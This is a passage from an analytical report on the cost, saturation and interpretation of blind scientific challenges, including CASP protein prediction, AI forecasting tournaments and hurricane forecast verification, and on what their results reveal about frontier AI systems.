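| Entry to first score | 80 to 215 days (est.) | About a year (est.) | When each question resolves | About 10 days |
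| Entry to full result | Over a year (est.) | About three years (est.) | About three months after the season (est.) | 50 days for the main ranking |

### CASP's grant and the gap in 2025

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported CASP's Prediction Center through a grant to the University of California, Davis, that started in 2012. The award for fiscal 2024 was $638,990, according to NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The money pays for registering entrants, finding and preparing targets, checking and scoring the models, and supplying the assessors with data. Submissions grew from 57,000 in 2018 to over 128,000 in 2024.

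If NIH paid the same amount in both years of a round, a round costs about $1.3 million, or roughly $12,700 per target and $10 per submission. In fiscal 2022, NIH added $297,890 for a detailed study of how accurate AlphaFold2's models are in different situations, according to NIH's *Prospective analysis to determine model accuracy performance and boundaries* (2022).

CASP's NIH grant period ended on 31 May 2025 with no renewal in place, eleven months before the first targets of the 2026 round were due. Google DeepMind helped fill the gap with a one-time gift. In autumn 2026, CASP's website still named NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) as its sponsor, but that doesn't show that NIH has renewed the grant.

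### When an entrant's owner pays for the test

DeepMind made its name in this field by winning CASP, which uses DeepMind's programs as a baseline and has a DeepMind scientist on its advisory board. A donor in that position can cause a problem without asking for anything, because organisers who hope for a second gift may avoid categories in which the donor does badly, or describe a poor result more gently.

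The choice of targets for 2026 shows no sign of this. CASP asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold3 struggles with, which would not normally favour the company that built it. Hard targets could suit that company if it has a better program that it has not yet released, but other teams could benefit just as much, and the request followed directly from the failures of 2024.

CASP's existing rules protect the scoring fairly well. Assessors can't compete in the part they judge, they see anonymised entries, and CAPRI separately evaluates many of the complexes. CASP also publishes the predictions, so outsiders can rescore them. These rules do much less to protect decisions made before anyone enters, such as which categories to include and which baseline to run. For those, organisers need an agreement that gives the donor no say over targets, rules, assessors or publication. They should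 publish the agreement and the amount, and the donor should pay in full before the organisers choose any targets. Money from several competing companies would be safer still, but it takes longer to raise, and a challenge that is about to close may not have time.

### Experiments that laboratories do anyway

CASP could not afford to commission the experimental structures it uses as answers. Laboratories determine them for their own research, and over sixteen rounds they have given CASP 1,300 targets. A laboratory mainly gives up time, because it has to keep its result private while a rival may be close to publishing the same structure. In return, it gets co-authorship and some help with its structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in 2024 a CASP assessor compared the predictions with the laboratories' cryo-electron microscopy data and could suggest improvements to three of the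 experimental structures.

Organisers can only test what laboratories happen to be studying. CASP's 2024 round had 26 RNA-only targets. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 such structures that year, so a test with several hundred would require paying for new experiments, and each RNA structure is still expensive to determine.

Assessors are the other large source of unpaid work. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the assessors did "an enormous amount of work" in 2024 and that CASP could not function without them. The 2026 round had five assessment teams, with evaluation scheduled for August to October. If each team put in the equivalent of two people working full time for those three months, the total would be 30 person-months. At $10,000 a month, that would cost $300,000, nearly a quarter of what the grant provides over two years. The true figure could easily be half or double that.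 Anyone starting a new challenge should budget for this work, because experts may not volunteer so much time for a challenge that isn't well known.

### Why the drug-binding challenges ended

The Drug Design Data Resource (D3R), based at the University of California San Diego, ran blind challenges on how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Its answers also came from work that others had already paid for. Drug companies generate large amounts of suitable data, but according to UC San Diego's *Pharmaceutical Companies to Share Data for Drug Design*, legal and technical barriers often stop them from sharing it. D3R's staff helped companies release it.

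D3R also ran a weekly test that needed no donations, because the Protein Data Bank's regular releases of new structures supplied the answers. According to NIGMS, entrants got the protein's sequence and the identity of the bound molecule five days before the coordinates came out, and had to predict how the two fitted together.

Even so, NIH closed the programme that funded the main challenges. In February 2020, Gilson and Amaro (2020) announced in *Drug Design Data Resource, Grand Challenge 4, second of two issues* that they had therefore suspended the challenges, which never resumed. CASP later took over part of the work, using data from Roche and Idorsia, and Michael Gilson of D3R helped assess the results. But the field went several years without its specialist test, although data and entrants were still available. A challenge that depends on a single funder should keep enough money in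 reserve to finish the round it has started.

The weekly test could become much larger. OpenBind, a British project, aims to determine 500,000 structures of proteins with bound molecules in five years, or about 1,900 a week. If it came close to that target and announced each batch a few days before release, organisers would have more answers than they could use, and would need to pay only for the software and someone to maintain it.

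### Computing and the wait for crystal results

Entrants normally pay for their own computing, so the cost rarely appears in an organiser's budget, but it affects who can compete. Mao and Yang report that the team with several first places in CASP's 2026 round adapted its system to Tianhe, an exascale supercomputer (one that can do about a billion billion calculations a second). They don't say how much computing time the team used, so nobody can tell how much of the lead a smaller laboratory could have matched.

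Predicting the crystal structures of some molecules takes millions of energy calculations. In the ranking half of the seventh test's results, Hunnisett and colleagues call for greater efficiency because of the "vast amounts of resources utilized in many cases." The CCDC recorded the processor time that groups used, but in its public summary it gave no total for any target and offered the figures only by email. Organisers should publish processor hours per target beside the scores, because a company choosing a method needs to know whether a success took a day on one machine or a month on a thousand.

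The crystal test also had the longest delay. Groups submitted generated structures in autumn 2021, and the test ended in September 2022. The CCDC planned to submit a paper in 2023, but the full results came out in October 2024, two years after the test ended and three years after those submissions. Participants and the CCDC's readers had the main findings much earlier. But by the time the details were available to people improving a method or deciding which one to buy, developers had probably changed the software several times.

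### Prizes and expert forecasters

Metaculus pays out $50,000 in each four-month season of FutureEval's main bot tournament. It also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments with $1,000 in prizes each. A year of three seasons and 26 short tournaments comes to $176,000, close to the annual figure of $175,000 in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026).

Prizes are easier to budget for than forecasters' labour. Metaculus gives no figure for what its Pro Forecasters cost, but if ten Pros each spent half an hour on each of 100 questions, their 500 hours of work would cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 a season at $50 to $100 an hour. Covering the 650 or so questions needed to detect a 2-point gap would cost about $160,000 to $325,000. Using five Pros instead of ten would halve the cost, but the median of a smaller panel is usually less accurate, so the bots would face a weaker baseline.

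Human baselines probably go out of date because new human forecasts cost much more than new AI ones. If a system makes five attempts at each of 500 questions and each attempt costs $1, a round costs $2,500. ForecastBench collects AI forecasts every two weeks, but in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was still comparing them with superforecasts from 2024.

### When a model is out of date before its score arrives

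Suppose a company releases a new top model every 90 days and enters its current one in a challenge at a random point in that cycle. The chance that it releases a successor before the score comes out is the number of days it waits for the score divided by 90. That chance is 11% for ForecastBench's preliminary ranking, which takes about 10 days, and 56% for the main ranking, which takes 50. A protein target that closed in mid-August 2026, such as M2435, had a wait of 108 days, so the company would certainly have replaced its model by then.

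An old score still shows what was possible on the day of entry, but it is much less useful to someone choosing a model now. Organisers can reduce this problem in several ways.

Organisers can shorten the delay by asking questions that resolve quickly, as MiniBench does. But this tests a narrower skill, since a forecaster who can predict next week's share prices may not be able to predict next year's elections. The outcomes also fall close together in time, so more of them are related.

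Rolling entry lets a new model start at once instead of waiting for the next round. FutureEval accepts new bots at any point in a season. A new bot starts on zero points, in the middle of the leaderboard, and its maker can improve it during the season. This makes bots harder to compare directly. Late entrants miss the early questions and have less time to build up a total, and if a maker changes a bot mid-season, its final score combines the results of different versions. Organisers can require a new name for each major version, but each version then answers fewer questions.

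A frozen copy solves that last problem. The organisers run the same model and scaffold, unchanged, in every round, so they can compare a successor with the old version on the same new questions and measure the gain directly. However, they have to pay to run a system that nobody would choose any more, and whose knowledge gets older every month. A company can also withdraw an old model from its servers. Organisers can avoid that by using models with downloadable weights, but the best systems are often not among them. If the copy searches the web, a change to the search engine can alter its forecasts even though the model is the same.

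If a challenge's outcomes stay secret after the assessment, as CASP allows for structures, organisers could also run a newly released model on them and add its score to the old results. They would have to label it a late entry, because discussion at the conference may already have revealed which approaches worked.

### Hurricane forecasts, where the outcomes come free

Weather forecasting has the cheapest blind test, because public agencies already measure the outcomes for other reasons. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of each active storm in its area at eight times from 12 hours to five days ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. After the season, the center compares each forecast with its "best track", a smoothed reconstruction of where the storm went, and the error is the distance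 between the two positions. The baseline is CLIPER5, a simple program that extends the storm's current motion using the record of past storms and uses no data on the current state of the atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's.

In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's average error ranged from 20 nautical miles for forecasts 12 hours ahead to 162 (about 300 kilometres) for those five days ahead. Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate from 12 to 72 hours ahead. This comparison left out the first two storms because the model was not yet available.

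DeepMind's lead was larger in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, gives figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in the comparison, and beat the center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. On storm strength it only matched the center, and an older method that combines several models beat both. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and Lowry published them four days after the last forecasts they covered. The center's own verification of the 2025 season took until 30 March 2026.

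The center's forecasters are not an independent baseline, because they have used AI models in their work since 2025. They could have matched DeepMind by copying it, but they sometimes choose not to. They prefer gradual changes to a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours while officials decide whether to evacuate a coast. During Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were much lower overall, but its forecasts jumped around at first. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure that steadiness, so organisers who use free outcomes should check that the usual score measures what users need.

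The sample is also smaller than it looks. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 named storms, and a model that misjudges a storm in the morning will probably still be wrong about it that night. A five-day comparison has even fewer cases because it can include only storms that last that long. The 30% lead could therefore shrink or grow noticeably by the end of the season, though DeepMind's overall performance is unlikely to be luck after two good years in a row.

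Free outcomes also make backtests cheap to check. In August 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts introduced a correction to its AI model, which had badly underestimated the strength of storms. In backtests on the 2025 season, the correction cut the model's error in storm strength by two-thirds. Storms after August will show whether it works as well on weather its developers had not seen.

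## Telling when a challenge has stopped being informative

A challenge is saturated when its scores can no longer separate better entrants from worse ones. Organisers usually suspect this when scores stop rising, but that can also happen because methods are stuck while the test still works. From 2000 to 2014, CASP entrants made no significant progress at predicting which amino acids in a protein lie close together. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy on the main measure stayed at around 20%. In 2016 the best groups almost doubled their accuracy, to just under 50%, and in 2018 deep learning raised it to around 70%. To diagnose saturation, organisers therefore need some idea of how good a score could be, and of what still separates the entrants.

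### When errors in the answer key set the limit

For single proteins, the median across targets of the best GDT_TS score passed 90 in 2020. It rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although AlphaFold3 had come out by then. In their overview of the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that predictions for most proteins are probably as close to the experimental structures as they can get, because those structures contain errors too.

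The only known version of a structure is the experimental one, so nobody can measure this limit directly, and the organisers inferred it from several kinds of evidence. Before 2020, the best scores on the easiest targets, where predictors could copy from a closely related structure, levelled off at about 90, which the organisers took as roughly the highest score to expect. In 2020, scores on about two thirds of the 96 proteins and parts of proteins were higher, so the estimate was a little low.

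Scores in 2020 were also lower where the measurements were poorer. The best predictions agreed most closely with high-resolution X-ray structures, less with low-resolution ones, and least with structures from cryo-electron microscopy. Measurement errors would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how hard the proteins were to predict, because laboratories tend to get their poorest data on unfamiliar proteins, which are also harder to predict.

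Individual disagreements are more convincing. The assessor Daniel Rigden looked at seven targets where the best models differed from the experimental structure in small regions. Of the 105 amino acids involved, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably changed their position. Entrants had no information about the crystal, and their version may be closer to the protein's shape in a living cell. On another target, T1029, entrants scored badly partly because the laboratory's NMR structure was wrong. The best predictions fitted the laboratory's data better than that structure did. According to *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*, researchers then used AlphaFold2's model to reanalyse the data and produced a better experimental structure.

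Experiments are still more accurate than predictions in the details. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. The backbones in a pair typically differed by 0.6 ångströms, while AlphaFold's predictions differed from experiment by 1.0. About 7% of the side chains that AlphaFold had placed with at least moderate confidence clearly contradicted the X-ray data, compared with 2% when one crystal structure was tested against data from another. The pairs were all high-resolution structures, so an average experiment would have a smaller advantage.

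GDT_TS is barely sensitive to differences this small, so organisers should try a stricter measure before deciding that a problem is solved. Stricter measures also have limits, because proteins move. According to *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, this movement makes it hard to tell whether a small difference between two similar models is real.

Organisers should also compare scores on individual targets, not just the median. In 2024 ColabFold, a server that runs AlphaFold2, had the same median as AlphaFold3 but scored more than 10 points lower on seven targets, three of which were viral proteins. A biologist choosing between the two programs would want to know about those differences.

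Most of the remaining low scores were for large proteins. In 2024, 21 of the 54 proteins and parts of proteins in the organisers' analysis had a best score below 90, and 18 of those 21 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids. This is partly due to the scoring measure, because a small bend in a long chain moves everything beyond it and so lowers the score. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that the best model for every target had the right overall fold.

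But some of the errors were real failures of prediction. AlphaFold3 and ColabFold tended to bend a long, straight fibre from the tail of a virus. The MULTICOM team knew that such fibres are normally straight, so it modelled this one in three overlapping pieces and joined them. For another protein, most entrants predicted straight helices, but the real ones were slightly bent. A third target was a fragment of a viral protein. It had probably folded differently from the whole protein because the laboratory had cut it short, and very few groups predicted the new shape.

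### When chance sets the limit

Forecasting questions rarely have errors in their answers, but chance limits how well anyone can score. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and a forecaster knows this. If it happens, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. If it doesn't, the error is 0.8², or 0.64. The expected Brier score is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

If an event has chance *p*, no forecaster can expect a Brier score below *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who says 100% for a likely event will usually score better than one who gives the true chance, but will do worse on average. For a whole challenge, the limit is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the questions. It is 0.25 if every event is a coin toss and about 0.01 if every event has a 99% chance, so it depends heavily on which questions the organisers choose.

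In practice nobody knows the limit, because most events happen only once and their true chances can't be observed. The limit also depends on what a forecaster could have found out by the deadline. An election that looks 80% certain from the national polls may be 95% certain to someone who has also found good local polls, which would lower that forecaster's limit from 0.16 to 0.0475. A system that searches better can therefore beat what had seemed the best possible score.

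Organisers can still estimate roughly where the limit is. Apart from luck, it can't be worse than the best score so far. *The copier line* analysed ForecastBench and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, no entry clearly beat the market price it was given. That could mean the market price is close to the limit, or that nobody has yet found a way to beat it.

Disagreement between good forecasters can help show whether they are close to the best possible expected score or can still improve. If one gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 80%, at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the true chance, their expected Brier scores must average at least 0.01 (the square of half the difference between their forecasts) above the best possible. Frequent disagreements of this size would therefore show that some forecasters can still improve. Agreement is harder to interpret, because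 forecasters may be close to the limit or may all be making the same mistake.

A forecasting tournament can stop being useful well before anyone reaches the best possible expected score. A forecaster whose probabilities are typically 10 percentage points off has an expected score only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's, and for one who is typically 5 points off, the difference is 0.0025. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, organisers would need up to about 785 independent questions to detect the first difference and 3,140 to detect the second. As forecasters improve, organisers may be unable to write enough questions to tell them apart.

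### When entrants share the same engine

In CASP's 2024 round, most of the 69 groups that predicted single proteins and described their methods used AlphaFold2, and nearly half used AlphaFold3. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) judged AlphaFold3 to be at or near the state of the art in every area. Groups differed mainly in what they fed into AlphaFold, how many models they generated and how they chose among them. Jianyi Yang's laboratory, whose three entries took the top three places, often removed loose parts of a sequence before running the program. These skills are useful, but a ranking based on them gives little evidence of whether a different kind of program could do better.

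The ranking may also have reflected access to AlphaFold3. At the time, entrants could use it only through a website that allowed 20 jobs a day per account, though they could register more accounts. Groups that didn't use AlphaFold3 led on single proteins in the first stage, and Yang's laboratory pulled ahead in later stages. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the daily limit held the laboratory back until it had time to collect more models.

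Organisers can check how much entrants add to the program they share by running it without changes. In 2024, when assessors counted only each group's first-choice models of single proteins, the unmodified AlphaFold3 server came second and was not statistically worse than the winner. Many of the leading groups were only slightly better than chance at picking the best of their own five models.

Organisers can also separate the entrants' contributions by fixing one part of the method. CASP invited each group to submit a sixth model, built from a standard set of related sequences, so that assessors could compare the prediction programs alone. Few groups submitted one, because it didn't count towards the ranking. The organisers also gave everyone thousands of ready-made models to test how well groups could select among them, but groups kept generating their own. Yuan and colleagues recommend counting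 the sixth model in the main ranking, and testing selection by having everyone choose five models from a fixed set.

Entrants can converge on one program long before a problem is solved. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classed more than 30% of the protein complexes as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. A better program could still stand out clearly, as AlphaFold2 did in 2020.

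### When AI systems reach the human baseline

AI systems had overtaken the public's median forecast on ForecastBench by October 2025, and the benchmark continued to rank them. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecaster median as a human reference point that AI systems may exceed, so matching it doesn't saturate the benchmark either.

Suppose an event's true chance is 80%. Superforecasters say 70%, one AI system says 75% and another says 80%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.17, 0.1625 and 0.16. With enough questions like this, the scores would rank the two AI systems correctly even though both forecast better than the superforecasters, because forecasts are scored against what happens rather than by a human judge.

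Human ability limits what a challenge can measure when people supply the answers. For example, ForecastBench scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast.

An old human baseline weakens only the comparison with people. The age of ForecastBench's superforecasts makes it harder to tell whether AI has caught up with today's experts, but it doesn't affect comparisons between AI systems on the same questions. Organisers who only want to rank AI systems could skip the human panel and spend the money on more questions.

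### Ways to renew or retire a challenge

CASP dropped a category once entrants had little left to add. In 2024, it tested how well methods could pick the best model of a single protein from those available. The best independent methods typically picked one that scored about 0.05 below the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking by AlphaFold2's own accuracy estimates typically reduced that gap to about 0.02. CASP therefore ended independent accuracy estimates for single proteins in 2026, but kept them for the places where chains touch in a complex. It also began asking entrants to estimate the accuracy of their own models of RNA, DNA and bound drug-like molecules.

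Poor progress alone is a weaker reason to drop a category. If in 2014 CASP had dropped its category for predicting which amino acids are close together, it would have missed the improvement two years later.

Organisers can also make a task harder by withholding information. In 2024, CASP ran a first stage without saying how many copies of each chain a complex contained. When it then supplied the numbers, more than 60% of 28 leading groups improved their models of the individual proteins. One group, KiharaLab, had modelled a complex with twelve copies of a protein when the real one has six. Once it knew the number, it also got the shape of the single chain right. The first stage revealed a weakness that the usual format had hidden. But fewer groups took part in it, so organisers who add such a stage should count it in the main ranking.

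Looking for harder targets works only if the organisers know what is hard. CASP's 2026 list of weaknesses included membrane proteins, although Kryshtafovych and colleagues had found no difference in accuracy between them and other proteins over the previous three rounds. That finding rested on only 15 membrane proteins or parts of them, so it was reasonable to check it by including more. The case for listing large proteins was much stronger.

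A new answer format can separate entrants that the old one could not. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. These ask for the values that the outcome has, for example, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. If two forecasters are both 97% sure that inflation will stay below 5%, a yes-or-no question about that threshold would hardly distinguish them. A quantile question would show if one expected 2% and the other 4%. Changing only the scoring scale, as ForecastBench did when it adopted the Brier Index, doesn't add such information.

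Metaculus refreshes its human baseline by having its Pros answer new questions each season, which keeps the comparison with people current. But if the Pros also improve, perhaps by using AI, the gap between them and the bots can stay the same even as the bots get much better. Entering an unchanged bot every season would help show whether this was happening.

It makes sense to end a challenge when stricter measures and harder targets no longer separate the entrants, or when finding new targets takes more effort than the results justify. CASP kept scoring single proteins in 2024, partly to find out where predictions still failed. This probably took little extra work, since many of those proteins were parts of complexes that CASP was testing anyway.

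### Keeping results comparable

Each of these changes makes it harder to compare results over time. If scores fall after organisers choose harder targets, they can't tell from the scores alone whether entrants have also improved. CASP handled this well when it withheld the copy numbers, because it also ran the usual stage and could compare those results with earlier rounds. Where it can, CASP also scores new entries by the previous round's criteria, which shows the effect of a new measure. To see the effect of new targets, organisers need to run an old method on them.

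Yuan and colleagues used ColabFold for this. From 2022 to 2024, the top group's average for single proteins on a stricter version of GDT_TS rose from 71.6 to 77.4, but ColabFold's average rose more, from 64.7 to 72.2, so the targets had probably become easier. The assessors then matched each 2024 target with a 2022 target on which ColabFold had done about equally well. The best scores from any group on the matched targets averaged 80.80 in 2022 and 81.01 in 2024, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92).

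ColabFold's developers updated its databases and moved to a newer version of AlphaFold2 between the rounds, so it was not quite a fixed baseline. If those updates improved it, the 2024 targets were harder than their matches from 2022, and the comparison understated progress. Organisers can avoid this by saving a complete copy of the old method, including its databases, and running it on the new targets.

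## Judging what a result says about frontier AI

EnsembleFold, which took several first places in CASP's 2026 round, only predicts the structures of molecules. GPT-5.1 is a general model that can answer a forecasting question from a short prompt. Cassi's forecasting system combines several general models in an elaborate scaffold. A good score for one of these systems is weak evidence about the other two, even though news reports credit the results of all three to "AI".

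### Model or scaffold

Metaculus's own bots in FutureEval help to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because nearly all use the same prompt. The prompt, which has changed little since 2024, describes the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview and includes the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The table shows a high-placed bot of this kind from each tournament, using results from Metaculus.

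| Tournament | Model or service behind the bot | Place among all bots |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
| October–December 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
| January–March 2025 | o1 | 1st |
| April–June 2025 | o3 | 2nd |
| Autumn 2025 | AskNews DeepNews, a news research service | 10th |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | Between 12th and 20th |

The models improved over this period, so the recent decline most likely reflects stronger competitors. By 2026 the best outside bot makers were getting better forecasts from the same models than the plain prompt did. According to its maker, the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question, and combines several forecasts. Metaculus repeats this description but does not attribute the win to any part of it.

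These rankings don't show how many points a scaffold adds. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against Metaculus's other bots and GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 against the whole field, but peer scores against different sets of opponents can't be subtracted. Estimates in months are easier to use. Metaculus's review of AI forecasting estimated that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress, and Alexander puts general models about six months behind the specialised forecasters. If either estimate is right, the scaffold matters a lot when choosing a forecaster today but much less when predicting what AI will be able to do next year.

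A model's score may also depend on how much time it has to reason. Among the Metaculus bots, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 with more reasoning time, up from 6.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9, up from 6.2. The older o3 scored 8.5. The confidence intervals for these scores are all several points wide, so the differences could be luck, but organisers should still record the reasoning setting along with the model.

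The same problem arises with specialised programs. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold3 was slightly better than AlphaFold2 on protein complexes, but that the difference disappeared when people used AlphaFold2 to generate a very large number of candidate structures.

The best way to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's is to run each model in each scaffold. Suppose an old model scores 50 with a plain prompt and 58 in a scaffold, while a new one scores 56 and 60. The new model scores 6 points higher with the plain prompt but only 2 points higher in the scaffold, so no single figure describes the progress between them. BioDesignBench, a test of AI agents that operate protein-design software, has two tracks. One compares agents that all use the same 17 tools, on a server run by Duke University's Romero Lab. The other compares toolmakers' own versions of the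 tools while keeping the model and prompts the same.

### Who designed Claude's proteins

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target molecule. A laboratory then made and tested them, so nobody could have known the results in advance. Horsman (2026) reports in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude produced at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets, and that 22% to 35% of the designs bound.

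The share of designs that bound is better evidence than success on 14 targets. Adaptyv, the company that did the testing, reported that 354 of 1,320 designs bound (quoted in Wilke 2026, *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*). If Claude spread its designs evenly over the 15 targets, it had 88 attempts at each. Even a method whose designs each had an independent 5% chance of binding would then succeed at least once on 99% of targets.

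Claude relied on specialist programs, including RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN, rather than working out the shapes of these proteins by itself. Its prompt of about 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) included instructions on which tools to use, how to filter the designs and which scores to trust. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes the achievement as "expert-level orchestration" of open-source models, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target.

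Wilke had wondered how Claude could beat human designers who had the same tools. Two days later, in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke accepted an explanation from the protein designer Brandon Frenz. The prompt told Claude to score its designs with ESMFold2, a folding program, only a few months old, that few designers were using yet. If Frenz is right, much of the credit belongs to ESMFold2 and to whoever wrote the prompt. That is plausible, but to confirm it, someone would have to run the same tools from a fixed script, without Claude, and test those designs in the laboratory too.

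In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. This is stronger evidence of a general model's knowledge of proteins than the result from Claude's pipeline, even if that pipeline turns out to produce more usable binders.

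### Coding agents on old protein targets

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general models could predict protein structures without using a program like AlphaFold. Twelve coding agents (models that write and run their own software) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on targets from CASP's 2024 round under fixed time limits. They could not use any other neural network. They could search databases of known sequences and structures in the open-book version but not in the closed-book version.

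The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases. Without them its mean was 24.1, so most of the structures it predicted that way were badly wrong. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold3 on proteins that had a close relative of known structure. When a search found no such relative, they scored less than half as much as AlphaFold3.

The targets were not blind for these agents. CASP last changed its public folder of targets from that round on 1 February 2025, 22 months before Zheng's team published the benchmark, and the agents' models had probably trained on later data. The low closed-book score suggests they could not reproduce the structures from memory, so memorisation probably isn't the main explanation for the results. The agents could also have found an answer in a structure database, but their search evidently did not find the target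 itself, at least for the targets without a match. AlphaFold3 was tested on the same targets in 2024, before their structures were public, so any leakage would make the agents look better by comparison.

In the open-book tests, an agent could find a related protein and write software that adapts its structure. That is impressive for a general model, and it was the standard way to predict structures for much of CASP's history. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Zheng's team draws, that people have "totally underestimated the power of coding agents on protein folding." The agents also did barely better than guessing when they tried to pick the better of two attempts using Rosetta, a long-established protein modelling program, or a traditional formula for the forces between atoms.

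Organisers could enter the same agents as servers in CASP to test whether the ability extends to new proteins. Running a plain agent alongside AlphaFold3 would take few resources compared with finding the targets.

### Familiar targets and new ones

A blind challenge rules out memorised answers, but a new target may still closely resemble something in the training data. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) shows how much a model can gain from such resemblance. Tu gave 22 language models the start of each of 668 little-studied bacterial and archaeal proteins and asked for the next amino acid. As a control, he repeated the test with the amino acids in scrambled order. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the scrambled ones. The GPT and Gemini models did hardly any better on real proteins than on scrambled ones.

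Fable 5.2 also beat every open specialist model of protein sequences that Tu ran, so "general model" describes it only loosely. Its developer seems to have trained it on a lot of specialist data. Like the specialist models, it did better on proteins from larger families, which would have had more examples in its training data.

Tu then tried 56 proteins that researchers first made public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. None had an older relative that matched it at half or more of its positions. The latest Claude models could still predict them. The models can't have memorised these sequences, so they must have been applying patterns learned from other sequences. Biologists do that too, and it is useful, but it may fail on a protein unlike anything in the databases.

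Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general models depend on this kind of prior exposure. As one control, Ouyang checked the models' written reasoning for signs of memorisation. Such signs are good evidence of memorisation, but their absence proves little, since Li and colleagues found that a model's reasoning about past events could appear free of hindsight even when the model benefited from knowing what had happened.

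Specialised methods also depend on familiar examples. In CASP's 2024 round, entrants mostly failed to predict RNA structures unless they could copy from a related structure. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that 65 groups from 46 laboratories entered, and that no prediction of a previously unseen natural RNA structure scored above 0.8 on TM-score, a measure of overall shape on which a perfect match is 1. OLE RNA was a partial exception, which entrants predicted well without a template, apparently by using patterns in related sequences. All the top groups involved human experts.

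The RNA targets were as blind as the protein targets, on which many of the same laboratories did very well. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think RNA predictions were worse mainly because few RNA structures are known, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. A high score on proteins was therefore not evidence that deep learning could predict the shape of any large biological molecule.

An average score can depend heavily on the mix of familiar and new targets. Suppose a method scores 90 on familiar targets and 40 on new ones. Its average is 80 if four fifths of the targets are familiar and 55 if three tenths are. Organisers should therefore publish the closest known match to each target and report separate scores for targets with close, distant and no known matches. For general models, organisers can only search public databases for matches, because developers rarely disclose their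 training data.

Similarity also matters in forecasting. A question about next month's inflation has hundreds of precedents, while one about a new kind of weapon may have none. A client who mostly asks questions with many precedents can reasonably rely on the overall score.

### From scored questions to useful ones

Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but people making decisions often want to know what will happen if they act. A conditional question asks for the chance of one event assuming that another occurs, such as a recession if the central bank cuts interest rates. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before he wrote, in late 2025, and found that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand the concept.

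Those systems are now out of date. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters but would not guess whether it was ahead of an average intelligent person. The institute expected better measurements within a few months. Until then, near-parity on ForecastBench or FutureEval is poor evidence that AI can compare policies as well as experts can.

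Organisers have to discard a conditional question if its condition never comes true, so they need to write more questions than they can score. If conditions have a 20% chance on average, organisers would have to write about 3,250 questions to get the 650 scored ones needed to detect a 2-point gap on FutureEval.

Some forecasting errors can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a system puts the chance of a recession at 30% if the central bank cuts rates and 10% if it doesn't. Its overall forecast must then lie between 10% and 30%, however likely a cut is. An overall forecast of 35% would contradict the other two. Passing this check shows only that a system's forecasts are consistent, and consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

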